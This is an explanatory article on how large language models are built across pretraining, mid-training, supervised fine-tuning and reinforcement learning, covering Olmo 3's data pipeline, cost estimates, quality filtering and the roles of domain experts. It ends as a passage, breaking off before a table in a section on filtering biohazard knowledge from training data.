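# Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning: how the stages of building a large model differ, and what domain experts do in each

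## The stages of training and the people involved

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers build them in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers train the model to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of existing text. In the later stages, they change how the model behaves, using far smaller sets of examples, judgements and tasks that people or other models have made for the purpose. Most of the doctors, lawyers, programmers and scientists whom AI developers pay for their professional knowledge work on these later stages.

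### What a training step does

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, and a rare word such as "warfarin" is usually split into more than one. The model's parameters (or weights) determine what it does with the tokens. These are adjustable numbers that set the strength of every connection in its network. A modern model has billions of them, and they start out random, so its predictions are random at first too.

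Training improves them by repetition. A formula compares the model's output with a target and reduces the error to one number, the loss. In pretraining the target is the token that actually came next, and the loss is high when the model gave that token a low probability. Calculus then supplies the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. A gradient step shifts all the parameters at once, by a small amount, in the direction that lowers the loss:

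$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here θ is the full set of parameters, L is the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Every stage of training uses this same operation, but the stages differ in their input text and in what counts as a good output.

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Commercial labs disclose little about how they train their models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes the main gaps in evidence about AI development to this lack of public information. Open projects disclose more. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and the researchers released the data from every stage. Most of them work at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which released a newer model,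 Olmo Hybrid, in March 2026. Olmo 3 is much smaller than the leading commercial models, so its figures are better read as a minimum for commercial practice than as an estimate.

Its pretraining mixture held 5.9 trillion tokens. Roughly three quarters came from web pages, and most of the rest came from academic documents and code. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

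Mid-training keeps the same task as pretraining, predicting the next token, but uses a smaller and more selective mixture. Developers pick out their best pretraining text and add mathematics, code and questions with answers. Ettinger and colleagues used 100 billion tokens for this stage, about a sixtieth of their pretraining mixture. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes using 150 billion tokens after 1.2 trillion of pretraining, and *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a recipe that uses 500 billion. On a test that requires the model to rebuild files exactly, that recipe raised the share of files rebuilt from none to 26.8 percent. Most of the gain came from training on records of changes to code.

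Everything after this goes by the name of post-training. It usually opens with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on prompts paired with answers that it should imitate. Such an answer is a demonstration. For a prompt x and an answer y of T tokens, *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) gives a loss that, for a single example, comes to

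$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The term after the logarithm is the probability that the model assigns to one token of the answer, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. The loss counts only the answer's tokens and falls as their probabilities rise, so each training step makes the model a little more likely to write that answer on its own.

Reinforcement learning (RL) supplies no answer to copy. The model makes its own attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the higher-scored ones more likely. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward:

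$$J_{\text{RL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x, y) \,\right]$$

In this formula, y is an answer the model itself produced, and r(x, y) is its score. The score may come from an automatic check against a known answer, a rubric (a list of weighted criteria), or a reward model (a second model trained on people's rankings of answers).

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) organises the field by whether the training text comes from outside the model or from the model itself. Outside answers can introduce behaviour that the model does not yet reliably produce, while training on the model's own attempts trains it on the situations those attempts lead to.

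Real projects don't always follow this sequence neatly. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and worked reasoning in mid-training, then trained on long documents so that the model could handle longer inputs. Between SFT and RL, they trained on 200,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer, which is one use of preference data. In an experimental branch, they went straight from the base model to RL, without SFT.

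| Stage | What the model sees | What training makes it do | Where the data comes from | Rough size | Who makes the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic papers, code, reference works | Predict the next token | Existing text, which software collects and filters | Trillions of tokens (5.9 trillion in Olmo 3) | Authors who wrote for other readers |
| Mid-training | A selected mixture with more mathematics, code and worked questions | Predict the next token | The best existing text, plus synthetic data | 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3, up to 500 billion elsewhere | The same authors, and other models |
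| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with answers | Imitate the answers | Demonstrations made for the purpose | About a thousand examples to a few million (2.27 million in Olmo 3) | General annotators, domain experts, other models |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts or tasks, its own attempts and their scores | Produce higher-scored attempts | Prompts with a means of scoring | About 105,000 prompts in Olmo 3 | Annotators, domain experts, exam authors, engineers, other models |

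The dataset sizes measure different things. Many of the 2.27 million SFT examples in Olmo 3 repeat a question with a different answer, so the number of distinct questions is lower. The RL size includes only the prompts, not the attempts the model writes in response, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens each in the Olmo 3 reasoning models.

Most of the computing goes into the base model. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, at an estimated cost of 2.75 million dollars. The base model took about 47 of those days and post-training took nine. Ettinger and colleagues later continued RL for another 21 days on 224 processors, which added about 8 percent to the original processor time. Bengio and colleagues describe pretraining as heavy in data and computing, and post-training as moderate in computing but "highly labour-intensive". They add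 that synthetic data, which models write or label, is reducing the human labour involved.

### One question, before and after post-training

Suppose a patient types, "Can I take ibuprofen while I am on warfarin?" Warfarin slows blood clotting. Ibuprofen is a common painkiller, and taking the two together raises the risk of serious bleeding.

A base model treats the line as the start of a document. On the web such a line might stand at the head of a list of frequently asked questions, in which case the likely continuation is more questions. An invented illustration:

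> Can I drink alcohol while I am on warfarin? What should I do if I miss a dose? Which foods should I avoid? How often will I need a blood test?

The same line might also open a thread on a health forum. Again an invention:

> Posted by marge_62 on 14 March 2011. My husband has been on warfarin since his valve operation and his back is agony. DaveT replied: I took ibuprofen with it for years, never had a problem, he'll be fine.

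Real base models behave in much the same way. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gives an example from the pretrained-only version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Given "What is the capital of France?", the model may add "(2 points)", as though the line came from an exam paper. *How language models are trained* (2026), a University of New Mexico teaching page, gives a more recent example from Ministral 3 8B, a small open model from Mistral AI. Given a request for three causes of the First World War, the base version continued it as a homework-help site, with user names, ID numbers and timestamps from November 2013. The randomness of the output was set very low, which encourages loops and stock phrases. A larger model under other settings may well produce something more sensible, but it would still be continuing a document.

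DaveT's reply shows why this matters for medicine. A base model can predict text accurately and still give bad advice, if people often post that advice. CSET reports that pretrained GPT-3 sometimes repeated the myth that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. If the text opens like a hospital leaflet, the model is more likely to continue with what a leaflet would contain, which can be good advice. CSET notes that specialists can get useful output from base models by wording prompts carefully.

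After post-training, the model treats the line as a question from someone who wants an answer. An invented example of a good one:

> You shouldn't take ibuprofen with warfarin unless your doctor or anticoagulation clinic has approved it. Ibuprofen can make bleeding more likely, especially in the stomach, and warfarin makes a bleed harder to stop. Paracetamol is usually a safer choice for pain, but regular use can affect your clotting tests, so the clinic should know if you need it for more than a few days. If you have already taken ibuprofen, black stools, blood in your urine or unusual bruising need medical attention straight away.

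Anyone can see that this reply addresses the question and the list of further questions does not. But a reader needs to know some pharmacology to judge the remark about paracetamol or to notice that a warning is missing.

### Four groups behind the word "expert"

In discussions of AI training, "expert" refers to people with quite different jobs. Engineers and researchers run the training. *Olmo 3* has nearly seventy authors, who among other things built the filters, chose the mixture of sources, tested learning rates and restarted runs that crashed. Their expertise is in machine learning, and their job doesn't require knowledge of other subjects, such as drug interactions.

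A far larger group consists of the people and organizations whose existing text ends up in the corpus. It includes the cardiologist who published a review of blood thinners, the hospital that put a warfarin leaflet online, and people who posted on forums. They wrote for human readers, often long before anyone thought of training a model on their text. Several lawsuits concern whether developers may use such work without consent, according to the University of New Mexico page. This group contributes a great deal of professional knowledge. For example, the pretraining mixture of Olmo 3 includes text from about 84 million academic documents.

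General annotators do paid work that requires care and good language skills but no professional qualification in the subject. According to the same teaching page, they are typically contractors of data-labelling companies, often in lower-income countries. They write demonstrations and compare pairs of answers. CSET calls comparing answers simpler and cheaper than writing them from scratch. A few annotators contribute before pretraining starts. For example, Ettinger and colleagues had annotators help identify types of document unfit for public circulation, so that a filter could remove private material such as bank statements.

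A domain expert has professional knowledge of a field such as medicine, law or programming. Developers or their contractors pay some of these experts to put that knowledge into training data. For the warfarin question, a pharmacist might write the answer, correct a model's draft, decide which of two replies is safer, or list the points any acceptable reply must contain.

An author and a paid domain expert may have the same knowledge, but they write for different purposes. About 7 percent of the RL prompts for the Olmo 3 reasoning models came from a collection of college-level questions and answers that domain experts had written for students' exams. Their questions were used in RL because somebody later collected them, so these experts are closer to the cardiologist than to the hired pharmacist. Late-stage datasets don't always depend on newly hired people, either. Ettinger and colleagues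 took most of their SFT answers from other models, including DeepSeek R1. The makers of those models have not published their full training data, so outsiders can't tell how much paid expert work went into training them.

The "experts" in a mixture-of-experts model are parallel sub-networks, not people. The network contains many of them, but only a few process any given token.

Developers mostly hire domain experts, such as pharmacists who know about drug interactions, for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, even though pretraining takes over 90 percent of the computing in a project like Olmo 3 and its corpus holds more medicine, law and science than any later dataset. This raises the questions of why, and of how far the pattern holds now that models write so much of the later data.

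## How pretraining works

Developers make most of the important decisions about pretraining before the main run begins, including what goes into the corpus (the body of training text). A full-scale run lasts weeks, and few organisations can afford to repeat one. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues recorded the inputs and outputs of each step.

### From web pages to clean text

Most corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a non-profit keeps adding to. Ettinger and colleagues took 104 of its snapshots, running to the end of 2024, which held 252.6 billion documents in total. Each page arrives as HTML, the code a browser uses to lay it out, so a program has to extract the readable text and discard the menus, scripts and footers.

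Extracting text from web pages can lose a lot of valuable content. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on a reasoning model it trained from scratch, describes standard extraction tools that drop mathematics and code but keep the sentences around them. A page on drug dosing could lose its formula and still look like clean text. Microsoft's engineers wrote separate extractors for the sites they valued most. For Wikipedia, they trained on the raw markup, which is about three times as long as the plain text, because it gave better results than the stripped versions.

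Ettinger and colleagues then used fixed rules to remove pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that were very short or very long, and pages with too many symbols or too much internal repetition. They also removed any page that a language classifier did not label as English. These rules cut the collection by 84.6 percent, to 38.8 billion documents.

Much of what remained was copies. Crawlers fetch the same page again and again, and websites republish each other's articles. Ettinger and colleagues removed the copies in three passes:

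- They gave each document a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its text, and deleted documents with matching fingerprints. This left 12.8 billion.
- They used a method called MinHash, which estimates how many short fragments two documents share, to catch near-copies such as one article under two different headers. This left 9.8 billion.
- They searched inside documents for passages of 500 bytes or more that also appeared elsewhere, and kept at least one copy of each. This removed 14 percent of the text and left 9.7 billion documents.

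Duplicates waste computing and encourage a model to memorise text word for word. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes an experiment in which models retrained on deduplicated text leaked much less private training data. But deduplication also loses some information, because people tend to copy good writing, so the number of copies is a weak sign of quality. Ettinger and colleagues deleted the copies first and later repeated the best documents on purpose.

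To find the best documents, the team used small classifiers to sort the web pages into 24 topics and, within each topic, 20 tiers of quality. The resulting 480 bins held about 8 trillion tokens. Academic PDFs went through a similar process. The team's crawler collected 238 million PDFs, and 108 million remained after text recognition, deduplication, the removal of personal information and further filtering.

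### Setting the mixture

With code, mathematics and encyclopedias added, the team had 9.3 trillion tokens to choose from. The mixture determines how much of each source the model trains on. The last column of the table shows the tokens in the mixture divided by the tokens available. A value below 1 means some of the source went unused, and a value above 1 means the model trained on some of it more than once.

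| Source in Olmo 3 | Tokens available | Tokens in the mixture | Share of the mixture | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Web pages with mathematics | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Research papers with typeset formulas | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.9% | 2.4 |
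| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.04% | 0.7 |

Ettinger and colleagues chose these proportions by experiment. They trained many tiny models, each with 30 million parameters, on 3 billion tokens of a different mixture. Using each model as one data point, they fitted a regression for each task in a set to predict results from the mixture. They then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average across the tasks, limiting any source to roughly four to seven passes.

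Other groups fit a formula to the same kind of data. Gan and colleagues describe one that predicts the loss on one type of text, i, from the share r of each source j in the mixture:

$$L_i = c_i + k_i \exp\left(\sum_j t_{ij}\, r_j\right)$$

Here c is the loss that no mixture gets below, k is a scale factor, and t measures how much source j helps or hurts on text of type i. A negative t means that more of the source lowers the loss. Researchers estimate all three from small training runs.

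The search for Olmo 3's web mixture favoured pages about science, mathematics and software. When the team tested the new mixture on models with 1 billion parameters, the average result improved, although results on 13 of 54 tasks got worse. Within each topic, the team then repeated the best pages and dropped the worst. In one example, they discarded the bottom 40 percent and used the top 5 percent seven times. The final mixture drew on about 3.15 billion web documents, or one in every 80 that the team started with.

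### Predicting the next token

A program called a tokeniser turns the text into tokens. Its designers usually build the vocabulary by starting from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the pair that occurs together most often, so rare words end up split. Microsoft used a 200,019-token vocabulary from OpenAI. Olmo 3's 36.5 trillion bytes of web text became about 8.1 trillion tokens, or roughly four and a half bytes per token.

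Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "Warfarin slows blood clotting." After "Warfarin slows blood", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The correct answer is the next token in the text, so nobody has to label anything. The standard name for this is self-supervised learning, which Singh, head of pretraining at the American company Arcee AI, uses in the talk *The Base Model is Dead* (2026). The model makes the same kind of prediction at every position in a document. Ettinger and colleagues trained on stretches of 8,192 tokens, and the network makes all the predictions for a stretch in parallel.

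The score is the cross-entropy loss. For a stretch of T tokens, it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where the probability is the one that the model gave to the token that really came next, given all the tokens before it. The formula closely resembles the one for supervised fine-tuning, except that here every token in the text counts.

If the model gives "clotting" a probability of 0.2, the loss for that token is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69, and at 0.9 it is about 0.11. Confident mistakes produce a high loss, such as 4.61 when the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.01. A model that gave every token in Microsoft's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 12.2 on each token, and an untrained model starts near that level.

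The formula doesn't measure whether the text is true, so DaveT's forum post about ibuprofen would count the same as a hospital leaflet that warns against it.

### Running the training and checking the model

The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model processed about 8 million tokens in each training step and took nearly 700,000 steps. The learning rate rose over the first 2,000 steps and then fell slowly towards a tenth of its peak. Ettinger and colleagues had planned one pass through the 5.93-trillion-token mixture but stopped training this model at 5.5 trillion tokens.

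The training run used 512 processors for about nine and a half days and then 1,024 for another 35. Each processor could handle 1,960 tokens a second. At that speed the run would have taken about 32,500 processor-days, but it took about 40,700, so roughly a fifth of the time went to crashes, restarts and other slowdowns. Engineers limit such losses by regularly saving a checkpoint, which is a full copy of the parameters and the state of the run.

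During the run, the team watches the loss curve. A healthy curve drops steeply at first, then declines slowly for a long time. But they can't tell much from the average loss about whether the model is improving at chemistry, so they also test checkpoints on separate tasks, which is harder than it sounds.

A high learning rate makes a model hard to evaluate in the middle of a run, because the parameters move around a lot and a checkpoint looks worse than the same model would after the rate came down. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues could lower the rate to zero at intervals to get a more accurate measure of its performance. This took too much compute at 32 billion parameters, so they averaged the weights of four checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart.

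Small or half-trained models tend to score no better than chance on multiple-choice questions and coding tasks. To get a usable signal from them, the Olmo 3 team measured how much probability a model gave to a correct written answer, adjusted for the answer's length. Microsoft AI similarly built nearly 40 private test sets that measure how much probability a model gives to held-out text. Ordinary question-and-answer tests turned out to be sensitive to trivial details. In one popular coding test, the prompt and the problems mark line endings differently, which alone can affect how a model responds.

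### Estimating the cost and the result in advance

A simple rule gives the number of arithmetic operations that a training run needs:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating the gradient takes about four more operations per parameter, which brings the total to about six. The rule leaves out some work, such as the comparisons between tokens in a long text, but it is close enough for planning. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, it gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations.

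In a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count, meaning those that process a given token. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes MiMo-V2.6-Pro as a model with 1.02 trillion parameters, of which 42 billion are active. Its pretraining covered 30 trillion tokens, including 3 trillion in a stage that mixed text with images, video and audio. The rule gives

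$$6 \times (42 \times 10^{9}) \times (30 \times 10^{12}) \approx 7.6 \times 10^{24}$$

This is about seven times as much as Olmo 3 needed. If the Olmo 3 cluster of 1,024 processors could run this training at the same efficiency, it would take around 230 days.

Before spending that much, developers want to know what they will get. They use scaling laws, which are curves relating the loss to the computing spent. Microsoft AI fitted this one:

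$$L(C) = A\,C^{-\alpha} + E$$

E is the loss that no amount of computing would remove, because real text is never fully predictable. The other term is the loss that training can still reduce, where A sets its size and α sets how quickly it shrinks. If α were 0.05, a value chosen for illustration, ten times the computing would remove about 11 percent of the reducible loss.

To fit the curve, engineers train a ladder of models with the same design at increasing sizes, then extend the curve to the size they plan to build. The smallest model in Microsoft's ladder had 365 million active parameters, about a hundredth of the final model's 35 billion. The team also uses the ladder to test proposed changes. When a new design reaches a certain loss, they use the curve to calculate how much computing the old design would have needed to reach it, then divide that by the amount the new design used. A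 ratio of 1.3 means the old design would have needed 30 percent more. Many promising ideas lose their advantage as the models grow, so the team looks for gains that hold at every size.

The curve applies to a particular model design and data mixture. Ai2 (2026) reported that Olmo Hybrid, its newer 7-billion-parameter model with a different internal structure, matched Olmo 3 on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, after training on 49 percent fewer tokens. Scaling laws also predict loss more reliably than they predict whether a model will give better medical answers or write better code.

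### From web text to code

Singh argues that the traditional pretraining mixture is disappearing because developers now choose data to prepare models for reasoning and software tasks. He points out that web sources made up roughly 85 percent of the mixture for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, while web text makes up only 15 percent for MAI-Thinking-1.

Microsoft's report confirms the 15 percent, but its categories don't match GPT-3's. Its mixture was 54.6 percent code, 15.8 percent science and engineering, 14.9 percent web text, 5.4 percent mathematics, 4.7 percent PDFs, 3.1 percent books and journals, and 1.6 percent text in other languages. Microsoft AI counted web pages about science or mathematics under those subjects, so "web text" covers only the remaining web pages. In GPT-3's mixture, a web page about physics would count as web text.

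The comparable figure for MAI-Thinking-1 is therefore higher than 15 percent. If every token in the science, mathematics, PDF and other-language rows came from the web, it would be about 42 percent. Some pages in the code category may also have come from the web, since Microsoft's system for processing web pages has a branch for code. So the drop from 85 to 15 percent overstates the change, but the change was still large. GPT-3 had no dedicated code dataset, according to Singh, while code makes up more than half of Microsoft's mixture.

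Not all developers have moved in this direction. Three quarters of Olmo 3's mixture was still web pages and only 7 percent was code, though the team favoured technical pages within the web portion. Microsoft's mixture was heavy in code partly because of what the company wanted the model to do, since it gave coding half the weight in the score it used to choose the mixture.

Developers disagree more about text written by other models. Microsoft AI kept it out of pretraining and tried to remove any that came in from the web. Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Data Summary* adds that synthetic data did help with judging quality and producing metadata, so models helped select the text. Arcee AI, by contrast, had models rephrase web text on a huge scale for its Trinity Large model, according to Singh. Some recipes also use pretraining data that used to belong to fine-tuning, such as conversations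 and worked questions.

### The skills involved, and how runs go wrong

Data engineers build the corpus. Ordinary software can't compare billions of documents with one another in a reasonable time, so the Olmo 3 team wrote its own deduplication tool and split the work into dozens of parts.

The training run needs specialists in distributed systems, who make thousands of processors work as one machine. Microsoft pretrained its model on 8,192 processors and kept spare machines ready to replace failed ones. It also set up its software so that two runs with identical settings would produce exactly the same model, which makes faults easier to trace. These specialists also influence the model's design. One alternative layout for Microsoft's model was 3 percent more efficient by count of operations but 18 percent less efficient when the team measured time, because the hardware ran it more slowly.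 Some of this engineering is now public. In October 2026, Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, an open training system for large mixture-of-experts models.

Other researchers specialise in optimisation, choosing the learning rate, the batch size and the optimiser, which is the rule for turning gradients into changes in the parameters. Bad choices can cause a loss spike, a sudden jump in the loss when it should be falling. If the loss doesn't recover, engineers go back to an earlier checkpoint and either skip the data that caused the spike or lower the learning rate. Microsoft's run had several spikes early on, and the loss recovered each time without intervention. Using its logs, the team linked the spikes mainly to code and to moments when too many tokens went to a few of the model's sub-networks. Changing the optimiser partway is another known risk. Earlier research linked such a switch to worse results,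 but Xiaomi made one after pretraining and saw no spike.

Leaked test questions are harder to spot because they make the results look better. Researchers often post test questions and solutions on GitHub, and these end up in the corpus. Microsoft AI noticed an odd sign of this when data meant to improve coding also raised scores on obscure general knowledge. The team removed pages from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets, from its training data, along with documents that closely resembled others. It found these methods helpful but imperfect, which is one reason it relies on private tests. Ettinger and colleagues set aside four tests and didn't run them on Olmo 3 before its release.

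When a filter removes too much, training continues and the loss curve looks normal. The most likely sign is a high loss on held-out text from the over-filtered subject, which a team will notice only if it has collected such text. Careful filtering takes context into account. For example, when Microsoft's engineers prepared code for mid-training, they removed web-page and image files from low-quality projects, where they were mostly standalone pages of little value, but kept them in the best projects, where they were usually part of a larger program.

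The most expensive mistake is a poor data mixture. Methods that choose a mixture with tiny models often assume that the best one at small scale will also be the best at large scale. Gan and colleagues call this the core assumption of RegMix, one of the methods that inspired the Olmo 3 procedure. Microsoft AI found a case where it failed. The team trained two models with 23 billion active parameters each on about 20 trillion tokens. One mixture was heavy in science and mathematics, and the other was about half code. In small runs, the science-heavy mixture had done better on held-out science text. In the large runs it led at first, but the code-heavy model overtook it around the middle of training and finished ahead on science.

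By the 6ND rule, each of those runs took about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice as many as the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 run. A lab that had trained only the science-heavy model would have had no reason to suspect a problem, because the curve looked normal. Microsoft AI suspects the problem came from two sources that contained good science but many near-duplicates. They made up 11.8 percent of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3 percent of the other. A small model could still learn from them, but a larger one probably ran out of new things to learn. The team now compares mixtures at several model sizes and gives more weight to how the results from each mixture improve with scale. For the final model, it retrained the leading candidates with about 2.8 times the computing used in the earlier search, and this time the best mixture stayed the same.

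## Domain experts in pretraining

Developers don't hire doctors, lawyers or programmers to write a pretraining corpus. Training a model to predict the next token takes a vast amount of text but no labels or model answers, and people have already written that text for other purposes. A hired specialist would also add very little text. An hour of writing at 30 words a minute produces 1,800 words, or about 2,400 tokens, which is about one part in 12.5 billion of a 30-trillion-token corpus.

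### The cost of commissioning a corpus

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training data of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They counted only the words and ignored the quality of the text. They assumed that writers produce 30 words a minute, which is slow for typing but leaves almost no time to think, and earn 3.85 dollars an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. They adapted earlier estimates for the cost of training, which covered hardware, energy and, for some models, salaries.

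On these assumptions, they estimate that the writing costs 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was above that range, at about 6,000 times.

The real cost of writing would be far higher. At their rates, a 5,000-word academic paper takes under three hours and costs 11 dollars, but they admit in a footnote that their own paper took much longer. They also priced the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 85,560 dollars, but its 15th edition cost 32 million dollars before printing, nearly 400 times as much.

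Kandpal and Raffel use the cost of rewriting the text as a measure of the work that went into it, and they argue that developers should pay the people who did that work. They don't suggest that anyone should commission a corpus.

The same method gives a rough price for a current corpus. Suppose a developer wanted 30 trillion tokens of new English text, about as many tokens as Xiaomi used to pretrain MiMo-V2.6-Pro. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 22.5 trillion words. The writing time would be

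$$\frac{22.5 \times 10^{12}\ \text{words}}{30 \times 60\ \text{words per hour}} = 12.5 \times 10^{9}\ \text{hours}$$

or a year of full-time work for about six million people. At 3.85 dollars an hour the bill comes to 48 billion dollars. At 100 dollars an hour, a round figure for professional work, it comes to 1.25 trillion. These sums are only an illustration. Real corpora contain code and repeated text, and a pharmacist who has to look up doses doesn't write 30 words a minute. At the *Britannica*'s cost of 80 cents a word, the bill would be 18 trillion dollars.

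### Experts who wrote for other readers

A corpus still contains a lot of expert work. The academic PDFs in Olmo 3's mixture contain 805 billion tokens. By Kandpal and Raffel's method, that text took about 335 million hours to write, which would be worth $1.3 billion even at $3.85 an hour. That is nearly 500 times the estimated computing cost of the 32-billion-parameter model.

Developers also give such material extra weight. The Olmo 3 team, for example, repeated mathematics and code but left out much of the ordinary web text. A mathematician's lecture notes might therefore appear in the training data several times, and a forum thread on the same theorem not at all. In a mixture like Microsoft's, programmers contribute more than anyone else.

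These authors wrote to meet their own readers' needs. A pharmacology textbook explains how warfarin interacts with other drugs, and a journal article reports a trial. Neither is likely to show how a pharmacist would answer a worried patient on warfarin who has already taken ibuprofen. Developers later pay for text of that kind.

Few of the people whose writing is used in pretraining receive anything from AI developers. Publishers including Wiley, Vox Media and The Atlantic have signed licensing agreements, as have Reddit and the image library Shutterstock. The Decoder, a technology news site, links OpenAI's interest in publishers to the value of high-quality text. But most training text comes from people outside these agreements, and Kandpal and Raffel know of no payment to the people who wrote the web pages that developers collect.

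People disagree about whether developers owe anything to those whose work they train on. When Kandpal and Raffel wrote, the New York Times, the Authors Guild and others were suing AI companies, and US courts had not settled whether training counts as fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's permission. Defenders of training on such work compare a model to a human reader. They argue that a software engineer who learns from a blog post about a programming language and later earns a promotion owes the blogger nothing. The comparison is weaker when the model competes with the people whose work it was trained on, as a model that answers legal questions may compete with people who write legal guides.

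Compulsory payment could also shut out all but the richest companies. Kandpal and Raffel's own figures show that, even at their low rates, the bill would exceed a tenth of annual revenue for eight of the ten organisations they examined, and all of it for three. They suggest royalties as an alternative to paying up front. Whoever ran such a scheme would first have to find the authors, and most web pages don't record the author's name in a machine-readable form. They would also need a way to divide the money. Measuring exactly what one text contributed would mean training the model again without it, which nobody can afford to do for billions of documents, and cheaper approximations may not be accurate enough to settle who gets paid.

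### Filtering billions of pages from a small sample

No team of experts could read billions of web pages and pick out the good ones. Engineers instead collect judgements on a sample and train a small program to imitate them. One of the best-documented examples is FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset from Hugging Face, the company that runs the model-sharing site. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how they made it from FineWeb, a cleaned collection of 15 trillion tokens of web text:

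1. Llama 3, a model from Meta, scored 460,000 randomly chosen pages for educational value, from 0 to 5. The team's prompt had it add up the score criterion by criterion. It also told the model to concentrate on knowledge at school level, so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts.
2. An embedding model turned each page into a list of numbers that reflects its content. The team fitted a linear regression to 410,000 of the pages, so that it could predict Llama's score from those numbers, and kept the other 50,000 for checking.
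3. The resulting classifier scored all of FineWeb, which took 6,000 hours of processor time. The team kept the pages that scored at least 3. They came to 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9 percent of the total.

The team then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each dataset. The filtered text raised scores from 33 to 37 percent on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, and from 46 to 57 percent on ARC, a set of school science questions.

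Hugging Face's researchers set the criteria in the prompt they wrote and chose the cut-off of 3 by comparing benchmark results. Llama, rather than teachers or subject specialists, rated the pages. Penedo and colleagues found that the classifier strongly favoured pages about education and history and reduced the amount of business, finance and law in the dataset. A guide to commercial leases may be useful to a lawyer but score badly as school material. Hugging Face warns in its notes on the *FineWeb-Edu classifier* that the classifier may do less well on specialised subjects and may overrate pages that merely look academic.

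The classifier also only roughly reproduces Llama's judgement. In Hugging Face's published results on about 47,000 held-out pages, it kept only 62 percent of the pages that Llama had scored 3 or higher, and about a quarter of the pages it kept were ones Llama had scored below 3. These errors are tolerable because the aim is to raise the average quality of a trillion tokens, and the benchmark gains suggest that it worked.

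Neither Llama's scoring nor the classifier involves checking a page's claims against other sources. The filter would probably drop DaveT's forum post about ibuprofen and keep a hospital leaflet, because leaflets read more like teaching material. A clearly written page that gave the wrong dose could also pass.

Later filters changed several parts of this design. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another dataset built from FineWeb, mentions a looser version of FineWeb-Edu that keeps every page scoring 2 or more, 5.4 trillion tokens in all. NVIDIA trained a similar classifier on the same sample of pages but took the scores from a different model, Mixtral. The Olmo 3 team ranked pages within topics, so a page about law is compared only with other pages about law.

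### Choosing what a model should not learn

Specialists have a more direct influence when developers want to keep a subject out of the model. Much of virology is dual-use: the same knowledge can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon. An engineer without training in biology can't easily tell which papers are riskier. Specialists label only a small collection, and software uses their labels to classify the rest.

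In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this approach with researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit group, and the UK AI Security Institute. They started from WMDP, a public test written by subject-matter experts. Its biology questions cover knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The experts had also assembled 24,453 papers on these hazardous topics and 66,360 on general biology.

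To find similar material in a web corpus, the team had Llama extract technical terms from about 15,000 of the hazardous papers. It kept the terms that were much more common in those papers than in ordinary biology, which left 6,178. Any document with two or more of these terms was suspect, and the stricter version of the filter deleted all of them. In a milder version, the team used a small classifier to recheck the suspect documents and put some of them back.

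The expert collection was almost all scientific papers, but hazardous knowledge on the web might also appear in a lecture or a news story. The team therefore had a model rewrite the papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles, and added these to the classifier's training data. Building and running the most thorough version of the filter took less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model.

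The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The table compares three of them. Random guessing would score about 25 percent on the hazardous questions.

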